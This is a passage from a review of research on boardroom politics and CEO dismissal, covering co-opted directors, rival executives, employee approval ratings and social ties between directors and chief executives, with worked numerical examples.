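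Choosing which traits to use in measuring faultlines is also difficult. Jiang et al., in *The consequences of nationality and educational faultlines for project teams*, argue that researchers should first identify which differences matter in a given situation. In an international team, nationality may matter more than age or gender. On a board deciding whether to dismiss the chief executive, the important difference might be between directors who approved a disastrous acquisition and those who joined later, which a measure based on age and gender would miss.

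People can also work across a faultline. Company performance can suffer when minority status on a board lines up with differences in skills and experience, but *Gender and racial minorities on corporate boards* finds that a chief executive can offset the damage by drawing on time served together and a common professional background with minority directors. *On the Right Side of the Faultline* (2024) finds that the relationship between a chief executive's place in board subgroups and their pay is stronger when the directors and the chief executive have served together for longer. Demographic similarity may therefore matter little between people who have just met.

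Directors who resemble the chief executive may also be loyal for reasons other than similarity. Chief executives may prefer new directors who are like themselves, so a similar director may be loyal because they owe the chief executive their seat, or because the two are friends. Replacing that director with someone less similar would then not reduce loyalty if the new director owed the seat to the same person.

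Fixed traits such as gender and education are least helpful for explaining why a director stops supporting the chief executive, because they do not change from one meeting to the next. Something else must have changed, such as the company's results, the director's view of who is likely to win or the arrival of a plausible successor.

### Executives who could take the job

The executives just below the chief executive may have the most to gain from a dismissal. Some of them sit on the board, where they can hear the other directors' views and show what they could do in the top job. Even so, researchers have often assumed that these executives stay loyal because they depend on the chief executive.

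In *Political Dynamics and the Circulation of Power*, Ocasio (1994) compared two accounts of how a chief executive's power changes over time. In the first, power becomes institutionalised and chief executives grow more secure the longer they stay, so the rate at which companies replace them should fall. In the second, power circulates because opposition builds up over time, especially when the company is in trouble, so the replacement rate should rise. Ocasio tested both accounts on American industrial corporations from 1960 to 1990 using event history analysis, which estimates the chance of an event in each period among those who have not yet experienced it.

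The rate of succession rose during the first ten years in office, as the circulation account predicts, and then declined slowly, as the institutionalisation account predicts. Economic trouble led to more successions when combined with a large board and long prior board tenure. Companies in trouble were also more likely to change chief executives when they had more inside directors, contrary to the usual assumption that inside directors are loyal to the chief executive.

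Ocasio measured succession, which includes retirement as well as dismissal. A chief executive appointed at 55 reaches the usual retirement age after ten years, so retirements, and not only challengers, may explain part of the rise in succession during the first decade. This rise also differs from Jenter and Lewellen's finding, using Parrino's rule, that the chance of dismissal fell with time in office.

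The later decline is hard to interpret too, because the chief executives who remain after ten years are not a random selection. If half of all new chief executives faced a 15% chance of replacement each year and half faced a 5% chance, and these chances never changed, the average rate would start at 10%. After ten years most of the higher-risk half would be gone, and the average would have fallen to about 7.5%, although nobody had become more secure.

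The result for inside directors is more surprising and has at least two possible explanations. One is that these executives want the chief executive's job. In a 2005 model by the economist Charu Raheja, inside directors reveal what they know about the quality of proposed projects in order to win outside directors' support as the next chief executive. This gives an ambitious executive a reason to tell the board things the chief executive would rather withhold.

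The other explanation is that dismissing a chief executive is less risky when the directors already know a good replacement. This can be true even if nobody plots and the candidate has never criticised the chief executive. In the earlier example based on Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, the incumbent was 70% likely to be bad and an unknown successor 50%, so honest discussion was possible only up to an expected dissent cost of 59% of the equity loss. If the board knows an inside candidate who is only 30% likely to be bad, the gap between incumbent and successor doubles. With everything else unchanged, the limit also doubles, to about 117%.

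More contenders for the chief executive's job do not always make a dismissal more likely. Two executives who both want the job may each prefer the current one to the other, particularly if the loser would have to leave the company. A chief executive who notices this can keep both hoping for the job. An executive with a good chance of getting the job in two years may also not want to risk it by joining a revolt now.

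Shen and Cannella (2002), in *Power dynamics within top management and their impacts on CEO dismissal*, looked more directly for the influence of rivals. They followed 387 large American corporations over time and studied dismissals after which an insider took over. If senior executives help push out their boss, their influence should be easiest to see when one of them gets the job.

Shen and Cannella proposed that such dismissals depend on whether the chief executive came from inside or outside the company, how long they have been in office, whether other executives sit on the board and how many shares senior executives own. Each could affect the balance of power at the top. For example, an outsider may have few allies among the existing managers, and executives who own many shares lose money themselves if the company does badly. Shen and Cannella concluded that senior executives other than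 the chief executive often play an important role in dismissals.

An inside successor is still only indirect evidence of a challenge. Independent directors may decide on the dismissal on their own and then appoint an insider because that person is available immediately and knows the business. Executives may also help bring down a chief executive and then see the board hire an outsider. Shen and Cannella's outcome measure therefore includes some dismissals that no rival caused and misses some that rivals did cause.

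Former chief executives can also be a source of opposition. Del Sordo's *Three Essays on Structural Power in Corporate Governance* finds that a poor fit between a new chief executive and their predecessor is important in explaining early dismissals. New chief executives may have less freedom than their title suggests if the predecessor controlled the succession or has not fully given up power.

Rivals rarely seem able to remove a chief executive whose company is doing very well. Del Sordo asked whether poor performance is necessary for dismissal, meaning that dismissals seldom happen without it, even if many poor performers keep their jobs. Among S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2021, dismissal typically occurred only when total shareholder return (share-price gains plus dividends) was in the bottom half of its range. A low accounting return on assets showed little sign of being necessary.

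This finding still leaves room for politics, because the bottom half of a range of returns can contain far more than half of all companies. If shareholder returns ran from −100% to +300%, the bottom half would extend to +100% and include nearly every firm. The finding rules out dismissals at companies with exceptional returns more clearly than at companies that are merely doing well. At the latter, one board could dismiss its chief executive while another keeps a chief executive with the same results, because the directors have different allies or successors in mind.

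### Employees' opinions as information for the board

Ambitious executives are a useful but biased source of information about the chief executive. Other employees also see how the chief executive runs the company, and most are not candidates for the job. In a study summarised by the Strategic Management Society, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) examined whether employees' opinions predict dismissals. They used approval ratings of chief executives from Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers. Their data included 1,252 yearly observations of 338 companies from 2010 to 2018.

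Chief executives with higher approval among employees were less likely to lose their jobs. This relationship was stronger when the company was performing well and financial analysts were more positive about it, and weaker when the chief executive had more power over the board. Wang and colleagues argue that employees have inside knowledge that profits and analysts' recommendations do not capture. Widespread disapproval may be the first sign of trouble when results are good, but the board learns less from the ratings when results are terrible because it already has a reason to act.

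Public ratings could also help with the coordination problem. Directors know that their colleagues can see a low rating on a public website, whereas they do not know whether anyone else has heard a complaint that one manager made to them. They can also mention the rating at a meeting without revealing a source or making a personal accusation.

It is less certain that directors use the ratings. Employees and directors may react to the same events, such as a failed product or a harsh reorganisation, in which case approval would predict dismissal even if no director looked at the ratings. People who post reviews may also differ from those who do not.

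The small number of dismissals is another limitation. At the 3.2% yearly rate that Jenter and Lewellen found with Parrino's rule, 1,252 observations would contain about 40. That is enough to detect a strong overall relationship, but it leaves few cases for estimating how the relationship varies with performance, analysts' views and the chief executive's power. The ratings also measure everyday approval, which is a poor guide to whether employees would revolt after a dismissal.

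## Directors appointed under the chief executive

Researchers call directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office "co-opted". They treat the joining date as a clue to allegiance, because these directors probably needed at least the chief executive's acceptance to be appointed. The investor Carl Icahn was blunter in 2005, describing directors as "cronies appointed by the very CEOs they're supposed to be watching".

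A co-opted director might be loyal to the chief executive for several reasons. A board seat brings pay, contacts and prestige, and people often feel they owe something in return for a favour. The director may also hope for more favours, such as another term or an introduction to a second board. Or the chief executive may have picked someone who already shared their views and so agrees with them without feeling indebted.

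These explanations differ over when the support should end. A sense of debt could last as long as the relationship. Support given in the hope of favours should fade once the chief executive can no longer grant them or the director no longer needs them. A director who sincerely agrees with the chief executive has no reason to change sides just because one of them is about to leave, but may do so if results are bad enough.

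### How a good record brings influence over appointments

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how a board can effectively supervise a chief executive who helps choose its members. In their model, the existing directors and the chief executive bargain, openly or tacitly, over who fills vacancies.

Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, set out the order of events:

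1. The chief executive's early results give the board a first indication of their ability.
2. The chief executive and the board bargain over pay and over how independent the board will be.
3. The board decides whether to investigate the chief executive further, which is costly, and may then replace them.

A board is less inclined to investigate a chief executive when it is less independent or when the chief executive has a good record. Suppose a replacement has a 50% chance of being good, and an investigation always reveals whether the incumbent is good. If the incumbent seems 60% likely to be good, an investigation raises the company's chance of ending up with a good chief executive from 60% to 80%. If an excellent record makes the incumbent seem 90% likely to be good, an investigation raises that chance only from 90% to 95%, and directors who find the task unpleasant may reasonably skip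 it.

The same record gives the chief executive bargaining power. Losing this person would reduce the chance of having a good chief executive from 90% to 50%, so the directors may accept a few colleagues friendly to the chief executive to prevent a departure. Those colleagues will still be on the board if results later deteriorate, when an investigation would be more useful.

The model predicts that boards become less independent the longer a chief executive stays, that more independent boards respond more strongly to performance, and that companies add independent directors after bad results. Hermalin and Weisbach wrote in 2003 that these predictions had strong support. They knew of no tests of some of its other predictions. For example, the model predicts that the share price will fall when a board fires a chief executive because of private information, since the dismissal reveals bad news,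 but rise when the reasons were already public.

### Counting co-opted directors

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, proposed several measures of a chief executive's influence over the board. The simplest is

co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ board size

A second version gives more weight to directors who have served longer, on the assumption that their influence grows with time:

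tenure-weighted co-option = years served by co-opted directors ÷ years served by all directors

The third counts the directors who, on this view, are most likely to supervise the chief executive properly:

non-co-opted independence = independent directors who predate the chief executive ÷ board size

A board of nine might consist of the chief executive, one other inside director and seven independent directors. The chief executive took office and joined the board six years ago. Two of the independent directors have served for twelve years, and the other five joined three years ago, as did the inside director. By the conventional measure, 7/9 of the board (78%) is independent, but non-co-opted independence is only 2/9 (22%). Co-option is 6/9 (67%), or 38% when weighted by tenure, because the co-opted directors account for 18 of the board's 48 combined years of service. To dismiss the chief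 executive, the two long-serving directors would need the votes of at least three co-opted colleagues.

Coles and colleagues calculated these measures for S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010, using nearly 19,000 yearly observations. On average, 69% of directors were independent and 47% were co-opted. Independent directors appointed before the chief executive took office held about a third of the seats. The share of independent directors stayed much the same however long the chief executive had been in office, but co-option rose steadily as new independent directors replaced old ones. A board can therefore look equally independent even as fewer of its members predate the chief executive.

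### Dismissal after bad results

Coles and colleagues then tested whether co-option changes the link between share performance and dismissal. They counted a departure as a dismissal if the chief executive was under 60, which gave a rate of 2.5% a year. Their main estimate was

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 3.82 × C − 2.15 × R + 2.02 × C × R + other factors

where p is the chance of dismissal, C is co-option and R is the company's share return over the previous year minus the market's. The other factors include company size, the chief executive's time in office and whether they also chair the board. The term that combines C and R shows how co-option alters the response to performance. The table shows what the equation implies when a company's return is 50 percentage points below the market's, compared with a company that matches the market.

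| Co-option | Odds of dismissal multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9 |
| 47% (average) | 1.8 |
| 79% (one standard deviation above average) | 1.3 |
| 100% | 1.1 |

By the measure that Coles and colleagues prefer, turnover-performance sensitivity was almost two-thirds lower for a board one standard deviation more co-opted than average. The overall share of independent directors made no significant difference. Co-opted directors were associated with a weaker response to performance whether or not they were independent, while independent directors who joined the board before the chief executive took office were associated with a stronger one.

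The equation implies that, at the same level of performance, a company with a more co-opted board was more likely to lose its chief executive, because the first term is so large. The combined term would outweigh the first only if the company's return were about 189 points below the market's, which almost never happens.

Part of this is probably mechanical. The main estimates compare different years at the same company, and co-option rises until a chief executive leaves and falls when a successor arrives. Departures therefore tend to happen when co-option is near its peak. The finding concerns how closely departures follow results and is weak evidence of how secure chief executives are overall.

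The age rule is a bigger concern, because it counts a chief executive who happily retires at 58 as dismissed. If chief executives with highly co-opted boards are more likely to leave early by choice, perhaps because they have been in the job a long time and become rich, their departures would be unrelated to bad results, so co-option would seem to weaken the board's response. Coles and colleagues allowed for time in office, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

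### Separating co-option from success

Successful chief executives may win friendlier boards, so Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time. This removes lasting differences between companies, but not changes within a company, such as the arrival of a better chief executive. It also excludes companies that had no dismissals during the period, leaving only 2,152 observations. Coles and colleagues found very similar results in a much larger sample when they controlled for differences between industries instead.

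They also checked whether co-option was just a stand-in for the chief executive's time in office, by using only the part of co-option that tenure does not predict. The effect on dismissals was in the same direction but less certain. It was no longer statistically significant when they also allowed the link between performance and dismissal to vary with other features of the board, such as its size and share of independent directors. The result was more robust with the tenure-weighted measure of co-option.

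Their most ambitious test used the American stock-exchange rules of 2002, which required a majority of independent directors. Companies without one added independent directors, who necessarily joined after the current chief executive. The reform was meant to make boards more independent, but it also made these boards more co-opted, for reasons unrelated to the chief executive's bargaining power.

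But other parts of the reforms, such as the sessions without management, also affected boards. Coles and colleagues therefore looked at how the apparent effect of co-option changed at companies that already complied with the majority rule, and attributed that change to the other reforms. They then subtracted it from the effect at companies that had been forced to add directors. The resulting estimate for the combined term was 8.9, compared with 2.0 in the main analysis, and was significant only at the 10% level. This estimate gives some support to a causal effect but is too imprecise to show its size. It also depends on the other reforms having affected both groups equally.

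### What the joining date leaves out

Directors count as co-opted if they joined the board after the chief executive took office, regardless of who chose them. A critic whom a large investor forces onto the board is therefore co-opted, while an old friend of the chief executive who was already a director and campaigned for the appointment is not. At a company still run by its founder, all the other directors may be co-opted, including those whom investors appointed to monitor the founder.

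Chief executives have also lost most of their formal role in nominations. Coles and colleagues report that the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, or the company had no such committee, at about 54% of companies in 1998 and 1.9% in 2010. When they used this formal role in place of co-option, they found no relationship with how sensitive dismissals were to performance. The date a director joined seems to matter more than the chief executive's formal role, which suggests either that chief executives influence appointments informally or that the date matters for some other reason.

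One possible reason is that new directors know less about the company and react more slowly. Coles and colleagues allowed for directors' average length of service and found similar results, so inexperience is probably not the main explanation. Another possible reason is that directors who served under a previous chief executive can compare the current one with a predecessor. They may also have taken part in a change of leadership, and be less inclined to think the incumbent irreplaceable. Directors who hired a chief executive might be slow to admit a mistake, but that would produce the opposite result.

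### When loyalty lapses

Comparisons between boards cannot show when an individual director stops deferring to a sponsor. The closest evidence comes from China, where the chair is the central figure on the board and listed companies must disclose independent directors' dissent. *Independent Directors’ Dissent on Boards* (Ma and Khanna, 2013) uses these disclosures to study whether independent directors defer to the chair who gave them the seat, and whether they stop when the relationship breaks down.

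Independent directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who appointed them had left the board, and in the last 60 days before the chair's departure or their own. According to Ma and Khanna, these 60-day periods made up 4% of an average director's time on the board but contained 27% of all dissent, so dissent was about nine times as frequent then as at other times.

The true ratio may be somewhat smaller. Sixty days is 4% of about four years, so the figure appears to be based on only one final period per director. Some directors would have had two, one before the chair left and another before they left themselves. If every director had two, the final periods would account for 8% of their time and dissent would still be about four times as frequent.

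The published version, *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2015), interprets the pattern as a breakdown of reciprocity: directors feel indebted for their seats and support the chair in return. The increase just before a departure fits the hope of future favours better than it fits gratitude, since there is little reason for gratitude to disappear in the last two months. A director who is leaving also has less to fear from the chair's anger. The increase after the appointing chair has gone is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that a personal obligation has ended or that a director chosen for agreeing with the old chair disagrees with the new one.

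Disputes may also cause some of the departures, since a director who quarrels with the board may decide to resign and record a dissent before leaving. A scandal could cause both the dissent and the departure. Ma and Khanna found more dissent at companies that were doing badly, and chairs are presumably more likely to leave such companies too. They allowed for differences between companies and boards, but it is difficult to allow for a crisis that breaks out a few weeks before a departure.

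When directors dissented, they tended to give mild, subjective reasons and seldom criticised management openly. Those with foreign experience dissented more, while academics, accountants and lawyers were not significantly more likely to dissent than others. Investors took dissent as bad news, and share prices fell by 0.97% around the announcement, relative to their expected level.

Directors can dissent for reasons unrelated to a sponsor. Jiang and Wan found that Chinese directors with more reason to care about their careers and reputations dissented more. *Dissenting Directors*, an article in a European law journal, points out that dissent is not always a sign of independence and can be disruptive or badly motivated. A director who objects after the chair leaves may be newly free to speak or resisting a successor out of loyalty to the old chair.

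Ma and Khanna are cautious about applying the results outside China. They suspect that Chinese data understate how often directors disagree, because a board that must publish any dissent will try harder to settle disagreements first. The Communist Party regularly moves chairs between the boards of state-owned companies, so a chair's departure may not end their relationship with the directors. Independent directors must leave after six years, so both sides know in advance when the relationship is likely to end.

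Unlike a dismissal vote, most of these proposals would not have decided whether the director's sponsor stayed. In a dismissal, the sponsor is still in office and will remain there if the motion fails. The Chinese results suggest that deference weakens once a director expects the relationship to end, which could make a chief executive's support fragile. A favour that a director values at 10 is worth 9 on average if the chief executive has a 90% chance of surviving, but only 3 if that chance falls to 30%. Each co-opted director who withdraws support lowers the chance further, and with it the value of the favours the others expect. A chief executive could therefore keep a loyal majority through a long decline and lose it within days. Neither the American nor the Chinese study tested this, and it would apply only to directors whose loyalty depends on future favours.

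### Whether co-option harms companies

Coles and colleagues found signs that co-opted boards are more generous to chief executives. An increase of one standard deviation in co-option was associated with 7% higher pay, or about $345,000 a year, and 3% higher investment in buildings and equipment. Pay was not tied more closely to the share price. They interpret the pay result as weak supervision, but it could also result from the chief executive's success. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a successful chief executive bargains for both higher pay and a friendlier board. The investment result is weaker evidence of generosity, because it disappeared when Coles and colleagues compared companies within industries, and because higher investment is not necessarily wasteful.

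The argument for co-option is that boards can be too quick to punish failure. A chief executive who expects to be dismissed after two bad years has little reason to begin a research project that will take eight years. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-opted boards, and especially their co-opted independent directors, to more innovation. It also finds that pay and turnover at these companies depend less on performance, and argues that this protection encourages chief executives to take risks on new ideas. Both sides therefore accept that co-option weakens the link between results and dismissal, but they disagree about whether this is bad for the company.

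Hasan and Miah (2025), in *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, reviewed 30 articles and concluded that most show co-option reducing company value. Some of the studies they describe link it to misconduct, accounting misstatements and a higher risk of default. Others link it to lower risk during the 2008 financial crisis and, in Australia, to a lower cost of raising money from shareholders. On research and development, one study found that companies with co-opted boards spent more, while another found that they put too much into inefficient projects.

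Counting these articles does not reliably show who is right. At least five of the 30 are about political or social co-option, such as rulers winning over local elites in Sierra Leone, not company boards. Only 17 dealt with the possibility that co-option and the outcome share a cause or that the outcome came first, and 70% covered American companies. Hasan and Miah also describe one study's finding on analysts' recommendations as favourable to co-opted boards in one passage and unfavourable in another.

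More recent work suggests that the effect depends on the chief executive. Tunyi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Co-opted Boards and the Obfuscation of Financial Reports*, applied standard readability scores to 9,620 annual filings by 1,076 American companies between 1996 and 2018. Companies with more co-opted boards wrote reports that were harder to understand, which can help managers hide bad news, but this was mainly true where the managers were less able. On average, reports were only 0.023 standard deviations harder to read for each standard deviation increase in co-option. Readers would not notice a difference that small, and it is weak evidence of serious harm.

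In preliminary results, Coles and colleagues found that company value rose with co-option at companies where research spending and other indicators suggested that the chief executive's specialised knowledge was especially important. They did not publish these results in detail because they thought the theory and the statistics needed more work.

The disagreement is partly about how well directors can tell a good project that has not yet paid off from a bad one. A co-opted board may give the chief executive time in either case. This helps shareholders if the chief executive is able and the early losses are a necessary part of a worthwhile project, but it costs them money if the losses result from poor judgement. A separate study that Coles and colleagues cite found that investors responded less favourably to chief executives' acquisitions the longer the executives had been in office, and linked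 the decline to the executives' growing control of the board. On that evidence, protection that was useful in a chief executive's early years could become harmful later, even with the same directors.

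## Friendships and shared backgrounds between directors and the chief executive

The date a director joined the board does not show whether the director and the chief executive are friends, so researchers have also looked for personal ties. American stock-exchange rules do not cover most of these ties. A director who has played golf with the chief executive for thirty years can still count as independent.

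### How researchers identify a social tie

The most direct way to identify friendships is to ask people about them. *Three Essays on Corporate Boards* (Kim, 2009) describes surveys in which people sort their contacts into close friends, other friends, people who are not quite friends, and acquaintances. Researchers count the first two groups as friendships. The answers reflect how people feel about each other, but people may not answer candidly, and they may not notice that they favour someone with a similar background.

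Other researchers infer ties from biographical records, which exist for nearly every director of a large company. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, counted a director as tied to the chief executive if they had at least two of six things in common: university, military service, region of birth, academic subject, industry, and another director with close ties to both. Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, required only one link, but chose links that make it more likely that the two people had met.

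| Shared background | Typical rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| University | Same institution at about the same age or graduation year | Contemporaries may never have met |
| Past employer | Overlapping periods at another company | Former colleagues may dislike each other |
| Outside board | Both now serve at the same other company | May reflect business between the companies |
| Military service | Both served | They may have served decades apart |
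| Region | Same broad American region or foreign country of birth | Millions of strangers qualify |
| Club or charity | Both are officers or directors of it | Dates are often missing |

Hwang and Kim's rule counts two people as socially tied if both were born in the Midwest and studied business, even if they first met at a board meeting. Suppose a random director has a 25% chance of sharing the chief executive's region, and a 20% chance each of sharing the subject and the industry. About 12% of directors would then count as tied by coincidence. Random errors like these usually make the effect of friendship look smaller than it is. But a shared background can also reflect something else, such as knowledge of the industry, which could bias the results in either direction.

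### Friends who count as independent

Hwang and Kim studied 93 of the hundred largest American companies between 1996 and 2005. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards had a majority of independent directors. When Hwang and Kim stopped counting directors with social ties to the chief executive as independent, the figure fell to 62%. At Cardinal Health in 2000, ten of the 13 directors were independent by the usual definition, but only five by the stricter one. One of the ten came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

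The clearest results concern pay. Chief executives earned about $3.3 million a year less, against an average of $12.8 million, when a majority of the board was independent by the stricter definition. Pay did not differ significantly when a majority was independent by the usual definition. Hwang and Kim think the extra pay at socially tied boards was not a reward for harder jobs or greater talent, because the part of pay that they attributed to social ties was followed by slightly lower profits.

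The evidence on dismissal is weaker. According to the article's abstract, chief executive turnover responds more strongly to performance when boards are independent by the stricter definition. In the dissertation version, Kim compares boards that all had a majority of independent directors by the usual definition. After a year of unusually poor returns, the chance of a departure rose by about 3.2 percentage points less if the board did not meet the stricter definition. But the p-value was 0.18, so a difference at least this large would appear about 18% of the time even if ties had no effect. The analysis also counts every departure, including retirements, although it adjusts for the chief executive's age.

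Friendship is also hard to separate from co-option. On average, 27% of directors were tied to the outgoing chief executive, while 25% were tied to the new one on arrival and 28% by the new one's third year. If chief executives bring in people they already know, some of their friends on the board also owe their seats to them.

### The French business elite

France is a good place to study social ties because much of its business elite comes from a few highly selective colleges, the *grandes écoles*, and published directories list their graduates. Bang Dang Nguyen, a finance researcher at Cambridge, used one to identify directors who had studied or worked with their chief executive. His sample contained 2,536 half-yearly observations of the largest listed French companies from 1994 to 2001.

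After equally poor results, boards were a little over a third as likely to fire a connected chief executive as an unconnected one, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *It's not what you know, it's who you know* (2012). A friend on the board might know that the bad results were not the chief executive's fault, in which case leniency could be good judgement. But Nguyen's *Does the Rolodex Matter?* (2011) reports that the result held after allowing for the chief executive's ability and for the better information that connected boards may have. Connected chief executives who did lose their jobs were more likely than others to find new and better ones.

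Kramarz and Thesmar (2006), in *Social Networks in The Boardroom*, studied all companies listed in Paris between 1992 and 2003. They followed three groups: former civil servants from the Ecole Nationale d'Administration (ENA), former civil servants from the engineering school Ecole Polytechnique, and Polytechnique graduates who had never worked in the civil service. Chief executives who had been civil servants tended to have directors from their own group, but those in the third group did not, so a shared school alone seems to have mattered little.

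Kramarz and Thesmar found that French companies were less likely to replace their chief executive after poor results if many directors belonged to the chief executive's network. This effect was large for former civil servants, but they may have kept their jobs partly because of political support, since the state had owned or regulated many large French companies. Like Hwang and Kim, Kramarz and Thesmar counted all turnover, not only dismissals.

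Large losses at individual companies are poor evidence of how much these networks matter. The Conversation's *France’s elite schools and their alumni networks* notes that the biggest French corporate losses occurred at companies with members of the chief executive's alumni network on the board. Its main example is Vivendi, which lost €23.3 billion in 2002 under Jean-Marie Messier, a graduate of both Polytechnique and ENA. But companies run by members of Kramarz and Thesmar's three groups held 65% of the assets of all listed French firms, so most of the largest losses would probably have occurred at these companies even if the networks had no effect. Messier also had to resign in July 2002 despite his network.

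### When a friend leaves the board

To get closer to cause and effect, Fracassi and Tate looked at what happened when an independent director died, or retired at or after the company's mandatory age, because the timing of such departures usually has little to do with the company's results. They found 967 of these departures among S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2007, of which 151 (17 deaths and 134 retirements) ended a tie between a director and the chief executive.

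They measured company value as the logarithm of the market value of assets divided by their book value, and compared the change after each kind of departure:

0.104 (tied directors) − 0.033 (other directors) ≈ 0.070

Value therefore rose about 7% more after a company lost a tied director than after it lost an untied one. The difference was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Retirements are also a less reliable test than deaths, since some directors stayed past the official retirement age and may have timed their departure partly according to the company's results. The pattern for deaths alone was similar, but with only 17 deaths of tied directors, the difference was not significant.

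Fracassi and Tate also found that companies made more acquisitions when more of their independent directors had ties to the chief executive. When a company with an above-average proportion of tied directors made a bid, its share price fell by about 0.8% over three days, compared with a 0.15% rise for other bidders. Shareholders in the more connected companies lost an average of $473 million per bid.

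These results suggest that friends question a chief executive's proposals less, but Fracassi and Tate did not measure dismissals. A board could approve a friend's bad acquisition and still fire the friend for it two years later. *A Clash of Cultures* (2022) studies turnover, which is closer to dismissal. Using sudden departures of directors, it finds that turnover depends more on performance when the chief executive and the independent directors are culturally further apart. Its explanation is that cultural distance makes information harder to collect. If so, distant directors might rely more on published results, which would produce the same pattern even if they liked the chief executive as much as other directors did.

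### Ties that help directors oppose the chief executive

Ties among directors can have the opposite effect, because it is easier to sound out a friend about a dismissal. Such ties are common. *Director Appointments* (Tu Nguyen, 2022) finds that in 9,801 appointments between 2003 and 2014, 69% of new directors had professional ties to the existing board, although only 13% of candidates did. A candidate with a tie was therefore about 15 times as likely to get the seat as one without.

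According to the study, this suggests that connections make coordination easier and the search for directors cheaper. Connected appointments were more common at complex companies, where investors also reacted better to them. But when the new director was connected to the chief executive, the share price reaction was worse and the director received fewer shareholder votes. Ties from education or social life made little difference, which casts some doubt on the importance of the shared universities and regions in Hwang and Kim's study, though the two studies measured different outcomes.

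Links to other companies can also give a director information that does not come from the chief executive. McClane and Nili (2021), in *Social Corporate Governance*, treated the deaths of serving directors as sudden breaks in the network. They found that governance failures tended to follow at poorly connected companies, even those linked to the dead director only through other people. Their example is Robert Napier, a technology expert at Hewlett-Packard who died in 2003. Soon afterwards, a company whose directors had served with Napier elsewhere turned out to lack a computer system for complying with tax law. This single case could easily be a coincidence. The same links can also spread bad practices. Tightly clustered networks were associated with backdated share options for executives.

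In *Network Centrality and Dissent Voting by Directors on Boards*, Zhang, Liu and Zhong (2024) used Chinese data to show that directors who were more central in the interlock network were more likely to dissent. This network consists of the links between companies that share directors, and a director is central if, for example, their seats connect them to many other directors. They argue that central directors have more information and more to gain from a public reputation for careful supervision.

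The effect was weaker for independent directors, on whom a dismissal often depends. As in Ma and Khanna's study, the dissent was not specifically about dismissals. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that connections in general make directors docile.

Closeness to the chief executive can itself produce opposition. Keeves, Westphal and McDonald found in 2017 that executives who flatter the chief executive come to resent and undermine the person they flatter. Someone who often praises the chief executive may therefore be a less reliable ally than they appear. The finding would apply most directly to inside directors, who are executives themselves. An independent director who sees the chief executive a few times a year has less need to flatter and fewer occasions to grow resentful.

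### A thinner network of directors

Some of the older research describes a business elite that has since become less connected. Richard Benton studied American board interlocks up to 2006 (summarised in Ciciora, 2016, *Corporate board 'interlocks' lead to managerial entrenchment*). Directors from companies where managers were firmly in control tended to form dense groups and join the boards of similar companies. Benton argues that this helped spread a passive style of supervision and protected managers even where large institutional investors held many shares. But companies that already favour passive directors would also choose them from similar companies, so the links may be partly a result of entrenchment.

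The network had begun to break up by the end of that period. Chu and Davis report in *Who Killed the Inner Circle?* that more than 90 people served on five or more major American boards in 1974, and at least 75 did in 1994. By 2012 only one person, the university president Shirley Ann Jackson, sat on five boards in the S&P 500.

Losing a few dozen such people matters because a director with n seats creates n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 links between companies. A director with two seats creates one link, while the lawyer Vernon Jordan, who held nine seats for much of the 1980s and 1990s, created 36. Chu and Davis attribute the decline to a change in recruitment. Boards used to prefer people who already had several seats, but after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom they began to see such people as overstretched. In 2004 an influential adviser to institutional investors began recommending that they withhold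 votes from directors with more than six seats. Fewer than ten people exceeded that limit, so the policy reflected the new attitude more than it caused the decline.

Chu and Davis repeated three classic analyses of how interlocks affect companies and directors, and found that the conclusions no longer held. Findings from the 1980s and 1990s that depend on a small group of directors who all know each other may therefore not apply to American boards today. These may include some findings on how directors shun dissenters. But directors can still be close friends of the chief executive even if they never meet on another company's board. In Fracassi and Tate's data, the most common links to the chief executive came from past jobs, clubs and charities, while shared seats on outside boards were among the rarest.

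### Which ties could make a director change sides

A director's decision to change sides depends more on whom they are tied to than on how many ties they have. A friendship with the chief executive makes voting for a dismissal more painful, and may make the director slower to blame the chief executive for bad results. Friendships with other directors make it easier to find out whether a dismissal would succeed. A tie to a possible successor could also make a dismissal less risky, as having a known inside candidate does.

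In the earlier example, a director who needed four of seven colleagues, each 60% likely to agree, had a 71% chance of success. Suppose two of the seven are trusted friends. If both say privately that they agree, the director needs only two of the other five, and the chance rises to 91%. If both refuse, it falls to 34%, and the director knows not to try. Two ties to the chief executive would not provide this information, and would make it harder for the director to vote for dismissal.

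The chief executive's friends may be the last directors to change sides, but their criticism could be the most persuasive. Suppose colleagues think the chief executive is equally likely to be good or bad, and an ordinary director would criticise a bad chief executive 60% of the time and a good one 20% of the time. Criticism from that director raises the chance that the chief executive is bad to 75%. If a friend would criticise a bad chief executive 30% of the time and a good one 2% of the time, the friend's criticism raises the chance to 94%. No study has tested whether directors reason this way, but if they do, one friend's change of mind could persuade several undecided colleagues.

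## What opposing or removing a chief executive does to a director's career

Warther's model and others like it assume that a director who opposes the chief executive and loses will suffer for it. Several researchers have since tried to measure the harm and find out whether opposition ever helps a director's career. Many independent directors hold or want seats on other boards, so they have reason to care how a fight at one company looks to people elsewhere.

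Economists and sociologists predicted opposite effects on a director's career. In 1983 the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued that outside directors try to build reputations as experts in supervising management. They added, in a passage quoted in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016), that a board seat is a more credible sign of expertise when it pays little. On this view, a director who helps remove a failing chief executive should receive more offers from other companies.

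Sociologists who study the corporate elite point out that many directors are top managers themselves. A director who strengthens a board against its managers threatens the interests of top managers as a group, and those who sit on other boards can make the director unwelcome there.

### Shunning by fellow directors

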